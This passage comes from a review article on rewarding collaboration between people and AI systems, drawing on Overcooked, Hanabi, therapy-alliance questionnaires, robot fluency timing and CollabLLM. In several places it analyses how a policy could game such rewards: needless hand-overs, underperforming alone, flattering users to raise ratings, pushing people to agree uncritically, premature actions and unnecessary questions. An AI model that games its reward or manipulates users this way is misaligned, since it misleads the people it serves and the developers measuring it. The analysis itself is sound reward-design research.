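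The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the divided kitchen, teams made almost exactly one constructive hand-over for every five points, whichever of the four agents they included. A soup earns 20 points in the standard game and takes three onions and a dish, all of which have to cross the counter, so each soup needs four hand-overs, or one for every five points. The score and the hand-over count therefore measure nearly the same thing. A high score in this kitchen shows that ingredients crossed the counter, but not how long the person spent waiting for them.

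The ring-shaped kitchen is the more useful warning because most office work resembles it. A person can usually finish a letter or a spreadsheet alone if the model is no help. Biswas and colleagues note that people may make up for an idle or inflexible agent, and the team's high score then hides the agent's failings. The division of work can also change without affecting the team's score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people with an AI partner tended to take over the deliveries and do less of the onion-carrying, with no observable change in performance.

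The team score is more informative when the partner can't do the whole job alone. Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that only put onions on the middle counter and left the rest to the agent. HSP, which had scored 120 with a copy of itself, scored 0, as did FCP. COLE scored 36 and MEP 43. The agents ignored between 76% and 100% of the scripted cook's offers. A partner that can cook alone can hide this by finishing the dishes itself. A developer training on team results could therefore learn more from partners that depend on the policy than from capable ones.

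### A bonus for cooperation

Once a program can count cooperation, a developer can also reward it. Biswas and colleagues trained agents with three of the four methods, FCP, MEP and HSP, on

reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence

and compared them with agents trained on the task reward alone. Over 5 million time steps, constructive hand-overs rose steadily with the bonus and hardly changed without it. The task reward stayed about the same either way. Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they report only the learning curves, not games in which people played with the retrained agents. So the agents learned to do more of what the count measures, and whether people would find them better partners is still open.

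A bonus of this kind can lead to reward hacking, because an agent could collect it through needless hand-overs. The definition rules out the most obvious cases. Two cooks earn nothing for passing an onion back and forth, because the onion travels in a loop. They also earn nothing for passing an onion across the counter if it never ends up in a served soup.

The definition doesn't rule out detours. Suppose the agent is standing beside the pot with an onion. The quickest move is to drop the onion in. If the agent instead puts it on the counter and the partner carries it to the pot, the hand-over counts as constructive because the onion ends up in the soup and never comes back, even though the detour wasted the partner's time. The definition depends on whether one action made another possible, not on whether the partner was better off. Checking the latter would require a comparison with what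 would have happened otherwise, as in the measures of causal contribution that researchers use among AI agents.

The damage a detour could do depends on the size of the bonus. Say a soup earns 20 points and each hand-over earns a bonus equal to the weight. At a weight of 0.3, an agent would need 67 extra hand-overs to make up for one lost soup, so the bonus mostly affects the choice between ways of cooking that are about equally fast. At a weight of 5, the four hand-overs for one soup would earn as much as the soup.

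The loop rule can also disqualify real help. In a simulated rescue mission described by Biswas and colleagues, a nurse gives a medical kit to a police officer to free her hands, then takes it back and treats a victim with it. The kit returned to its owner unchanged, so the exchange counts as a loop. Their remedy is to record in the kit's state that the nurse passed it on temporarily. But somebody then has to judge which temporary transfers were useful, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

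*NestRL* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard in its own version of Overcooked. All agents receive 10 points for a finished dish and 0.5 points when one of them interacts with an object. Repeated interactions with the same object earn nothing, so agents can't accumulate points by picking up and putting down one onion. But the reward doesn't measure whether the first interaction helped anyone.

### Do people prefer the partners they score well with?

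People may not care how their team worked together, as long as it wins. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out a colour or number in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and the best possible score is 25. Players aren't allowed to talk, so they have to judge a partner almost entirely by its moves and the result.

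The analysis covers 241 people, who each played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, so they had a financial reason to want a partner who scored well. After each set of games, they rated statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding, which gave a teamwork rating between 0 and 35.

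Siu and colleagues had AI agents play thousands of games with one another and took ten measures that need no human player. Three of these are an agent's scores when it plays with a copy of itself, with other agents trained by the same method, and with unrelated agents.

Four measures describe patterns in the moves. The first is the variety of an agent's moves, measured by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of moves of each kind. With 20 kinds of move, an agent that always makes the same one scores 0 and an agent that uses all 20 equally often scores 3.0. The second applies the same formula to pairs of a move and the response to it. The third, instantaneous coordination, is how much one player's move helps predict the partner's next move. The fourth, context independence, is high when each situation goes with one particular move.

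The last three measures are the frequencies of moves that are plainly bad or good given what the player knows. The correlations with people's teamwork ratings were:

| Measure | With the random bot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with agents trained the same way | – | 0.234 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
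| Variety of actions | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Variety of moves and responses | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Context independence | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.218 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.421 | 0.166 |

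The random bot picks legal moves at random. It averaged about 1 point when paired with a copy of itself, while every other agent in the pool averaged more than 20, and people gave it the lowest ratings. One such extreme case can produce a correlation almost by itself. With the bot included, the figures largely reflect that people prefer a competent partner to an incompetent one. The right-hand column excludes the bot, so it shows how people choose among competent partners, which matters more for a model that is already competent.

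The human-AI score there accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. People whose team scored 10 points more, a huge difference in this game, rated their agent about 2 points higher out of 35. They were paid by the point, yet they only slightly favoured the partners they scored well with.

Siu and colleagues find it especially surprising that an agent's scores with other AI agents predict people's ratings better than its scores with those same people, but the evidence for this is thin. Scores with a copy of the agent predict ratings better only when the data include the random bot, and the order reverses without it. Scores with agents trained the same way are slightly ahead, at 0.234, but that figure covers only the five agents trained by reinforcement learning. The right-hand column rests on seven agents at most, so one agent with an odd style can shift a correlation a good deal,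 even though hundreds of people rated them.

The result for unrelated agents is more damaging to common practice, because researchers often use an agent's score with unrelated AI partners to predict how well it will work with people. People rated the two agents that scored highest with such partners, at about 16 points, markedly lower than the agents they liked best. Those favourites were trained with off-belief learning, a method that teaches an agent to act on the information in the game rather than on private conventions. They scored between 12.5 and 15 with unrelated AI partners, but they scored higher with people than the top two did.

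### Mistakes that a partner can see

Some bad moves are obvious to any player. Discarding a card that you know would fit on a pile is never better than playing it, at least within that turn, and playing a card that you know doesn't fit loses the team one of its three lives. Siu and colleagues gave players a button to click whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, a term they deliberately left undefined. Discarding a card known to be playable accounted for 13% of the clicks that followed a discard, and playing a card known not to fit accounted for 43% of the clicks that followed a play. All the agents except the random one rarely make either move, so players flagged these moves far more often than their frequency alone would predict.

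Among the non-random agents, a rise of one percentage point in the first kind of mistake went with a rating about 9 points lower, or 26% of the scale. None of these agents made the mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the players never saw a difference of a full percentage point, and the size of the effect is less believable than its direction.

The second kind of mistake shows how a measure can reward the wrong behavior. The random bot played known misfits less often than almost any other agent because it lost so quickly that it seldom knew enough about its cards to make that mistake. A developer who rewarded an agent for a low rate of such plays would also reward it for losing early. The bot's low rate also explains why the correlation in the table is positive, as if people liked the error. When Siu and colleagues left out both the random bot and another agent with very short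 games, the correlation fell to −0.155.

A brilliant move can also look like a mistake. In the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, observers at first took the program's 37th move in one game for an error, but it turned out to be decisive. Such a move does no harm when the observer is an opponent, but a teammate may lose trust and stop following the plan. Siu and colleagues suggest either training the agent not to make such moves or explaining them to the person beforehand. The first option gives up some performance to make the agent's moves look sensible, whereas a reward based only on the result would favor performance.

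### No general-purpose reward

Siu and colleagues hoped to find a measure that could replace human judgement during training, but they found only weak to moderate predictors, even in a game without conversation or most other complications. They therefore doubt that anyone will discover a general-purpose reward for training agents to collaborate with people in less restricted settings. They advise combining the score with measures of how the agent behaves.

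Siu and colleagues also expect the right blend to differ between tasks. People may like varied moves in Hanabi because an agent that discarded on every turn would be useless. On a production line, they would probably want a partner that does the same thing every time. The researchers are more hopeful that the score and avoiding plainly bad moves will apply to other tasks, since both make sense in many of them.

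The doubt is reasonable, but the evidence for it has limits. Each correlation covers only one measure. Siu and colleagues tried to combine all the measures, but these overlapped so much that the estimates became unstable, so nobody knows how well a good combination would predict people's ratings. Individual ratings also vary with a person's mood, so no measure of an agent can correlate perfectly with them. Still, at least for Hanabi, the study rules out the assumption that a better score is enough to satisfy people's preferences.

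People's preferences can also depend on things the score doesn't measure. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent and let people encourage, discourage or leave neutral three of its behaviours: delivering dishes, putting onions in the pot and plating soup. People perceived the agent as more effective and more enjoyable when they could use these controls. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that people sometimes care about how a result is reached as well as the result itself. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), researchers asked 73 people to rate Overcooked agents on whether they adapted, got in the way or were frustrating.

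### Better than the better member?

Another weakness of a raw team score is that it depends on the members' individual ability. A strong model paired with a confused user may still produce a good report. One refinement is to subtract from the team score what the members could have achieved separately.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define *human augmentation* as a human and an AI together doing better than the human alone, and *human-AI synergy* as the two together doing better than either alone. They compared results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

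Two tasks from one of these experiments show how the comparisons can diverge:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, which would look like a success if the team were compared only with unaided people. But the team would have done better if the people had accepted every answer the AI gave. With the birds, each member evidently knew something the other didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, combinations outperformed the better member when the human was better (*g* = 0.46) and fell short when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

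In most of these experiments, people chose between fixed options with the help of older kinds of AI. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. In October 2026 it drew on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As in that review, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, so most of this research can't show whether people and AI did better together than the AI would have alone. The human checks on the agents' work were small, but the results closely match those of the earlier review, which was done by hand, and this makes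 a gross error less likely.

These averages may understate what partners can achieve once they know each other. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the first review. In a typical study, people completed 30 trials in one session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, it tended to be positive (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval included zero. No study varied feedback deliberately, so the difference may have other causes. Still, people may need to see an adviser be wrong a few times before they know when to overrule it.

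Synergy is a clear improvement on the raw score for evaluating a finished system, but using it as a reward creates problems. Developers need to know how well the person would have done alone on each task, and a person who has already solved a problem can't approach it fresh with the AI. The AI's solo score is easier to get, but if it came from the same policy during training, the policy could raise its reward by doing worse alone. Developers could avoid that by taking the solo score from a fixed earlier version of the policy.

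A more basic problem is that a team's result can improve even as collaboration disappears. On the hotel reviews, the team scored 4 points below the AI alone, and a policy could close that gap by persuading people to agree with it without thinking. Measured synergy would then rise from −4 to 0. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

### What the result cost the user

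A good result may also require far too much work from the user. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*) describes a mathematics professor who used language models to help prove a new theorem. One suggested conjecture led to a useful insight, but most of the attempted proofs contained subtle errors. The professor later concluded that working alone would have been faster, though the collaboration would count as a success if judged only by the finished theorem.

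Shen and colleagues propose to follow the quality of the work as the user puts in more effort. They derive three quantities from that curve:

- **Overall utility** is the best quality reached at any point, averaged over tasks.
- **Refinement gain** is how far that best point lies above the first full draft.
- **Usability drop** is the quality lost if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress, compared with carrying on to the end.

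They tried this on travel planning. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o, knew the traveller's preferences and worked with an agent for up to 30 rounds. Another model scored each version of the plan between 0 and 1 by checking it against common sense and the traveller's constraints. They tested four models, each with and without an extra step for deciding whether to involve the user.

Most of the improvement came in roughly the first five rounds, after which quality levelled off. In five of the eight combinations, the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft. The best model, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, did benefit from having a user, scoring 0.617 alone and 0.680 and 0.681 in its two collaborative versions. But when the simulated user gave up once progress stalled, the simple version lost 21% of its quality and the version with the extra step lost 35%. A reward based on the best result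 would be nearly the same for both versions, even though an impatient person would notice the difference.

These results come from older models on a single task, with no real users. The number of rounds is also a crude measure of effort, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Reading a ten-page itinerary and typing "yes" each count as one round.

A developer could turn the idea into a reward by subtracting a charge for effort:

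reward = quality − λ × rounds

Suppose one model brings the job application letter to 8 out of 10 in two rounds, and another brings it to 9 in ten rounds. If λ, the number of points subtracted per round, is 0.1, the second model scores higher, 8.0 to 7.8. If λ is 0.2, the first scores higher, 7.6 to 7.0. The right value of λ depends on how much this writer cares about the letter and what else they have to do that evening, so no experiment can settle it.

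For a student doing homework, the formula should reward effort instead of penalising it, because the effort is part of the learning. As it stands, the formula would give close to full marks to a model that supplied every step of the answer. Shen and colleagues include such a student among their cases, and they don't want agents simply to minimise effort.

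## Can teamwork and rapport be measured by questionnaires or observed behaviour?

If the result of a task doesn't show how well two partners worked together, a developer can ask them or watch them. Psychologists have done both for decades, mostly with people, and engineers who build robots for shared workplaces have borrowed their methods.

### The parts of rapport

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into three parts. *Mutual attentiveness* means each partner focuses on the other, *positivity* is friendliness and care, and *coordination* means they respond to each other smoothly and predictably. Each part can occur without the others. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated but not friendly, and people who avoid bumping into each other at a busy crossing are coordinated but pay little attention to each other.

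Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose that the importance of each part of rapport changes over time. New acquaintances expect friendliness and forgive some awkwardness. People who know each other well can do without constant pleasantness but expect things to run smoothly. If the same applies to work with a model, a reward based on first conversations will put too much weight on warmth. Their proposal is still a hypothesis, since almost all the research they reviewed concerned first meetings.

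Either the partners themselves or outside observers can rate teamwork and rapport. Observers can count single acts such as smiles, or give an overall impression of a short clip. Counting suits attention and warmth. Coordination consists of too many small adjustments to count, but people can still see it. In one experiment, judges watching split-screen videos of mothers and children saw more synchrony when the two had been interacting than when the researchers had spliced together footage of people who weren't interacting with each other at the time.

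The same review found that people formed better impressions of partners who smiled, nodded and leaned forward. The average correlation was about 0.3 in the studies with the strongest designs and between 0.15 and 0.18 in the rest. These are correlations with being liked, not with task performance. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also note that a person can show attention and warmth without feeling either, and the other person may still feel rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other person's perspective.

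### Goals, tasks and bond

Psychotherapy has a more direct measure of working together. The *working alliance* between a client and a therapist consists of agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks for achieving them, and an emotional bond. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual short questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory. After a session, the client rates 12 statements, four for each part, from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"). One task statement is "I have gained a clearer understanding of what changes I can make". Each part's score is the average of its four ratings. Therapists fill in a matching version.

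The three parts are not always distinct in practice. *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics* merges the task and goal scores because they were highly correlated.

The alliance between therapist and client predicts how well therapy works. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275 for therapy over the internet and about the same for face-to-face therapy. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. This is an unusually consistent result for psychology, but a correlation of 0.275 accounts for less than 8% of the variation in outcomes. Some of the correlation may also arise because clients who are already getting better have a reason to think well of their therapist.

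The link between alliance ratings and outcomes may also be unsuitable for training. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* separates two reasons for a high rating: the therapist's clients may generally rate them highly, or this client may report a stronger alliance than the therapist's other clients do. Therapists whose clients generally rated them highly were no more likely to have clients with good outcomes. The client-specific part was associated with better outcomes, but it doesn't separate a good match from a client's general habit of giving high ratings. A model that serves millions of people is like a single therapist with many clients, so training it to raise its average rating would improve the part that did not predict outcomes in this study.

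The study also found no correlation between the strength of alliance therapists generally reported and the strength their clients reported (r = −0.01), so the result of a questionnaire depends heavily on who fills it in.

Robotics researchers have adapted the alliance statements for machines. The questionnaire in *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (2020) includes "The robot and I trust each other" and "I believe the robot likes me". *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) groups similar statements into bond and goal parts, and people rate each statement from 1 to 7. Some statements, such as "I find the system's actions confusing", are reverse-scored, so a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a high total.

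### Reliability and validity

A scale is *reliable* if it gives about the same reading when nothing relevant has changed. It is *valid* if it measures what its makers say it measures. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are reliable but not valid.

For questionnaires, the most common check of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people answer the items consistently. If there are k items with equal spread and an average correlation of r between them,

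α = k · r / ( 1 + (k − 1) · r )

If the items in a questionnaire have an average correlation of 0.4 with each other, three items give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.67 and nine give 0.86. Researchers usually regard values above 0.7 as acceptable and above 0.8 as good. But nine rewordings of "I liked it" would also produce a high alpha, so a high alpha doesn't show that the items are about teamwork.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaire scales for people working with AI. The first measures how cooperative the partner seemed, with items such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The second measures the sense of being a team, including the person's own contribution. People rate each item from 1 to 6. To check the scales' validity, the researchers tested them on 409 people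 who played the card game Hanabi, checked facts with a chatbot or used a route planner for electric cars.

Attig and colleagues checked the validity of their two scales in two ways. First, scores should correlate strongly with closely related qualities, such as transparency, and less strongly with more distant ones. Second, scores should differ between partners that differ in quality, so 94 of the participants played Hanabi with another person, with an agent that followed rules derived from human play, and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers report that both scales passed. However, participants learned whether they had played with a person or a machine just before they filled in the scales, so their answers may partly reflect what they think of machines. This weakens the comparison with human partners, but not the comparison between the two artificial agents.

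A third kind of validity is whether scores predict later outcomes, as alliance scores predict recovery. Attig and colleagues designed the new scales to measure how cooperation feels rather than what it achieves.

### Four chatbots with nearly the same score

A valid scale can still be nearly useless for choosing between good partners. Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, had 28 people who look after relatives talk to four versions of a therapy chatbot. The versions differed in their instructions and worked examples, and the fourth also used a different language model. Each conversation lasted about five minutes, with at least eight turns. Afterwards people rated it from 0 to 10 on the four items of the Session Rating Scale, a short alliance measure:

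| Average rating | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship (felt heard, understood, respected) | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Goals and topics | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Approach or method | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Total out of 40 | 29.6 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 32.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the versions may still have differed in quality. Totals varied between people by 7 to 9 points. If a person's ratings of two versions correlate at 0.5, it would take about 60 people to reliably detect even the 2.9-point gap between the first and last versions, and about 3,500 to detect the 0.3-point gap between the last two. People also discussed different problems with different versions, and most stopped at the minimum length. Wang and colleagues suspect that paid online participants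 give less thoughtful feedback.

Scores can also be high and nearly equal with human therapists and after longer treatment. In the trial *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, two quite different therapies had average alliance scores of 5.92 and 5.87 out of 7 at the end of treatment.

Nearly identical ratings can mislead training, because the group-relative method magnifies small differences between them. Suppose a policy has four conversations about the same problem and people rate them 8, 8, 8 and 9. The method turns these ratings into advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, the same values it would produce if one of four answers to a maths problem were right. If the 9 came from a person in a good mood, training reinforces that conversation as strongly as it would a correct answer. Such errors cancel out only over a very large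 number of conversations.

Wang and colleagues also ran an automatic empathy scorer on the chatbots' replies, and its scores didn't match people's ratings. On helping users explore feelings they hadn't expressed, version 4 got the highest average from people and the lowest from the scorer. The scorer had been trained on single replies to posts rather than whole conversations. A developer who switched to the scorer to save money would have trained towards a different chatbot.

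### Timing

Observing behaviour avoids the questionnaire altogether. The best-developed example comes from robotics, where Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, defines *fluency* as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. The measures of it need only a record of who was doing what and when. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, explain them with a packing job, in which a person seals a box and a robot delivers it:

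- *Human idle time* and *robot idle time* are the periods when each is doing nothing.
- *Concurrent activity* is the time when both are working.
- *Functional delay* is the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the step that depends on it. It is negative if the robot sets off before the person has finished sealing the box.

To find out whether these measures match people's impressions, Hoffman showed online participants videos of a simulated person and robot working together. The participants rated eight statements, such as "The human-robot team worked fluently together" and "The robot was uncooperative", which was reverse-scored. Functional delay correlated most strongly with these ratings. Human idle time also correlated with them, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not.

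*Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with videos of a real robot and about 50 viewers for each measure. Changing the timing barely affected most of the eight ratings. Functional delay had very weak effects on only two statements. The clearest effect was that viewers were more likely to agree that the team worked fluently when both partners were active at once for 49% of the time instead of 28%. This measure, concurrent activity, had made no difference in Hoffman's study. The newer study doesn't settle which measure is best, because it compared only three videos for each measure and joint idleness fell as joint activity rose. But a developer who had chosen a timing reward based on Hoffman's study would have chosen a different one after this study.

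The raters in both studies only watched. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), people took objects from a robot themselves, before and after its settings were adjusted to suit them. Functional delay fell and human idle time rose, and the researchers counted both as improvements. Neither change was related to how fluent the handovers felt (the correlations were about 0.1 in magnitude).

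### Good and bad causes of the same reading

It may seem odd to count human idle time as an improvement. Hoffman suggested that viewers may see it as a welcome chance to rest. A person waiting for a slow chatbot would take a different view, although the log would look the same. The other signs that a developer can collect without a questionnaire are just as ambiguous:

| Sign | A good cause | A bad cause |
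|---|---|---|
| The person is idle for longer | The model is handling its part, so the person can rest | The person is waiting, or doesn't know what to do next |
| The person interrupts more | They already see where the model is heading | The model has misunderstood and won't stop |
| The person repeats a request | They liked the result and want the same for another page | The model ignored the request the first time |
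| The person corrects the model more | They expect it to use the correction well | It keeps making the same mistake |
| The person edits the model's text heavily | The draft helped them discover what they wanted to write | The draft was useless |
| The person returns the next day | The work went well | The job is unfinished, or they no longer feel able to do it alone |

Low readings are no easier to interpret, because a writer who makes no corrections may be delighted with the work or may have given up and left.

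Context can narrow down what a behaviour means. A request repeated within ten seconds in nearly the same words probably means that the reply missed the point, while a similar request an hour later about another page probably doesn't. Edits to the facts in a reply suggest that it contained errors, while changes to its tone suggest a difference in taste. But a person or another model has to interpret the cases to sort them this way, so the measure is no longer a simple count.

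### Predicting the client's answers from the transcript

CARE uses a language model for this interpretation. The model reads the transcript of a counselling session and predicts how the client would answer each of the 12 alliance statements. Li and colleagues trained it on transcripts and client ratings from 793 text-based sessions between 82 clients and professional counsellors on a Chinese online platform. They also trained it on a written reason for each of the 9,516 ratings. GPT-4o drafted these reasons and two counselling experts revised them. They tested the model on clients whose sessions were not in its training data.

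| Correlation with clients' ratings | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session's own counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| CARE trained without written reasons | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The counsellors took part in the conversation, yet they judged the client's view less accurately than CARE, a fairly small model that read it afterwards. But CARE was only modestly more accurate than predicting the overall average for every session. Its average squared error was 1.00 for goal, 1.05 for task and 0.70 for bond, while the spread of the clients' ratings implies that predicting the average would give errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. CARE is therefore better at ranking sessions than at predicting the rating of any one of them.

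Some of CARE's mistakes show what a transcript leaves out. One client arrived ten minutes late, apologised for having fallen asleep, thanked the counsellor for waiting and left early. CARE predicted a bond score of 4.25, citing the polite words, but the client's actual score was 1.25. Another client said that counselling had helped, then gave shorter and shorter answers. CARE predicted a task score of 4, and the client gave 1.

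Li and colleagues then applied CARE to 2,236 other sessions, 300 of which researchers had labelled for what the counsellor did and how the client reacted. Predicted scores were lower in sessions where clients reacted badly to support, and higher where they reacted well to being challenged. Reacting well to support was not significantly associated with the scores. This suggests that a good alliance takes more than agreement and comfort. But the scores were CARE's own predictions, so the pattern may partly reflect associations CARE learned in training.

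### What changes when the measure becomes a reward

Researchers validate a scale on partners that nobody designed to score well on it. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, including behaviour that was rare or absent during validation. The scale must therefore stay valid for the trained policy as well as the initial one.

The questionnaire statement "I believe the robot likes me" may work well in a study that compares several robots. People will tend to agree with it more if a robot hands them parts at a convenient height or waits while they finish a step, and those are signs of a good partner. But suppose a language model were rewarded according to how strongly users agreed with such a statement about it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Considerate behaviour, such as remembering how someone likes their drafts laid out, might raise the rating by a full point, but only in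 the one conversation in five where it is relevant, for an average gain of 0.2. Writing "I really enjoy working with you" might raise it by half a point in every conversation. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, training would strengthen the compliment faster than the considerate behaviour.

The usual checks might not reveal the problem. A flattered person may also agree that the model appreciates and respects them, so the bond items would still correlate and Cronbach's alpha would stay high. Reverse-scored items wouldn't help much either, because they catch people who agree with everything, and a flattered person will sincerely disagree with "I feel uncomfortable with the robot".

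Adding items to a questionnaire makes this kind of reward hacking harder, since a compliment does little to raise ratings of agreement on goals. But many items begin with or imply "I had the feeling that", and a policy can produce that feeling directly. For example, it could seem clear about its aims by announcing them at the start of every reply, without pursuing them any better. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) have already trained a counselling model on satisfaction and alliance questionnaires filled in by an AI judge.

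A policy rewarded for low functional delay can score well by starting every step early, even when it has guessed the wrong step. Timing measures seem safer given Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's point that coordination is hard to fake, but they were writing about people, who have limited conscious control over their timing. Users might not object to these early starts. In *Human-Robot Teamwork*, Hoffman reports that participants in a construction task preferred a robot that anticipated their actions, even though this led to errors and made the work no more efficient.

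Developers can test for this drift by keeping a second measure out of the reward, such as how well people do the next task without help. If the alliance score rises during training and the second measure doesn't, the score has probably stopped measuring the alliance. The test becomes less trustworthy once developers use the second measure to choose which version of the model to keep, because they are then selecting for it too.

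## How can a reward credit a question whose benefit comes several turns later?

Even a trustworthy score for a whole conversation doesn't show which of the model's messages were responsible for it. This problem is worst for clarifying questions. Suppose a user writes "help me improve this draft" and the model asks who will read it. The user still has the same draft, so a rater who compares the question with a complete rewrite will probably prefer the rewrite, even if it is written for the wrong reader. The question helps two or three messages later, when the user's answer leads to a better draft.

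Ordinary RLHF scores each reply on its own, so it favours a confident guess. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that instead scores a reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. In one test case, a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python language-processing toolkit. Without this training, the model immediately writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user requested. The user corrects some of this, but the final version is still wrong. The model trained with CollabLLM first asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors, and its final function passes every test.

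Wu and colleagues then scored just the two opening replies, and neither of the scores they used would have taught a model to ask a question. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the complete function, which looked more finished. A score for task success gave both replies zero, because one contained wrong code and the other contained none.

### Scoring a reply by its possible futures

CollabLLM calls its score the *multiturn-aware reward*. To compute it for one reply, the training program:

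1. continues the conversation for a few turns, with a language model playing the user;
2. scores the conversation as a whole;
3. returns to the same reply, continues it differently, and averages the scores.

If h is the conversation so far, m the reply, f a sampled continuation and g the user's goal, the reward is

MR(m) = E[ R*(h, m, f | g) ]

where E is the average over continuations. The score R* for a whole conversation has three parts:

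R* = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score

Task success compares the final solution with a reference solution. For code it is the share of tests passed, for mathematics whether the answer is right, and for documents the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the document shares with the reference. The middle term subtracts a penalty for length, of at most 1. The last term is an AI judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

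In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues sampled three future conversations for each reply, looking at most two turns ahead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, including PPO and *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO takes pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. They used the multiturn-aware reward to determine which reply in each pair was better.

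Suppose the policy can either guess what the user wants or ask. The guess leads to a correct solution in one of its three futures, and the question does so in two. These numbers are illustrative:

| Average over three futures | Guess | Question | Question's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Token penalty | −0.40 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Judge's score | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
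| Total | 0.43 | 1.22 | 0.78 |

The question earns a much higher reward, as it should, but 38% of its lead comes from the judge's score, almost as much as the 43% from task success.

That becomes a problem when the request was already clear. Suppose both replies now succeed in all three futures, the guess has a token penalty of 0.20, and the other numbers stay the same. The guess scores 1.30 and the needless question scores 1.55. In the coding and mathematics experiments, λ was 0.0005, so 0.30 points from the judge offset the penalty for 600 tokens, far more than a short question and its answer use.

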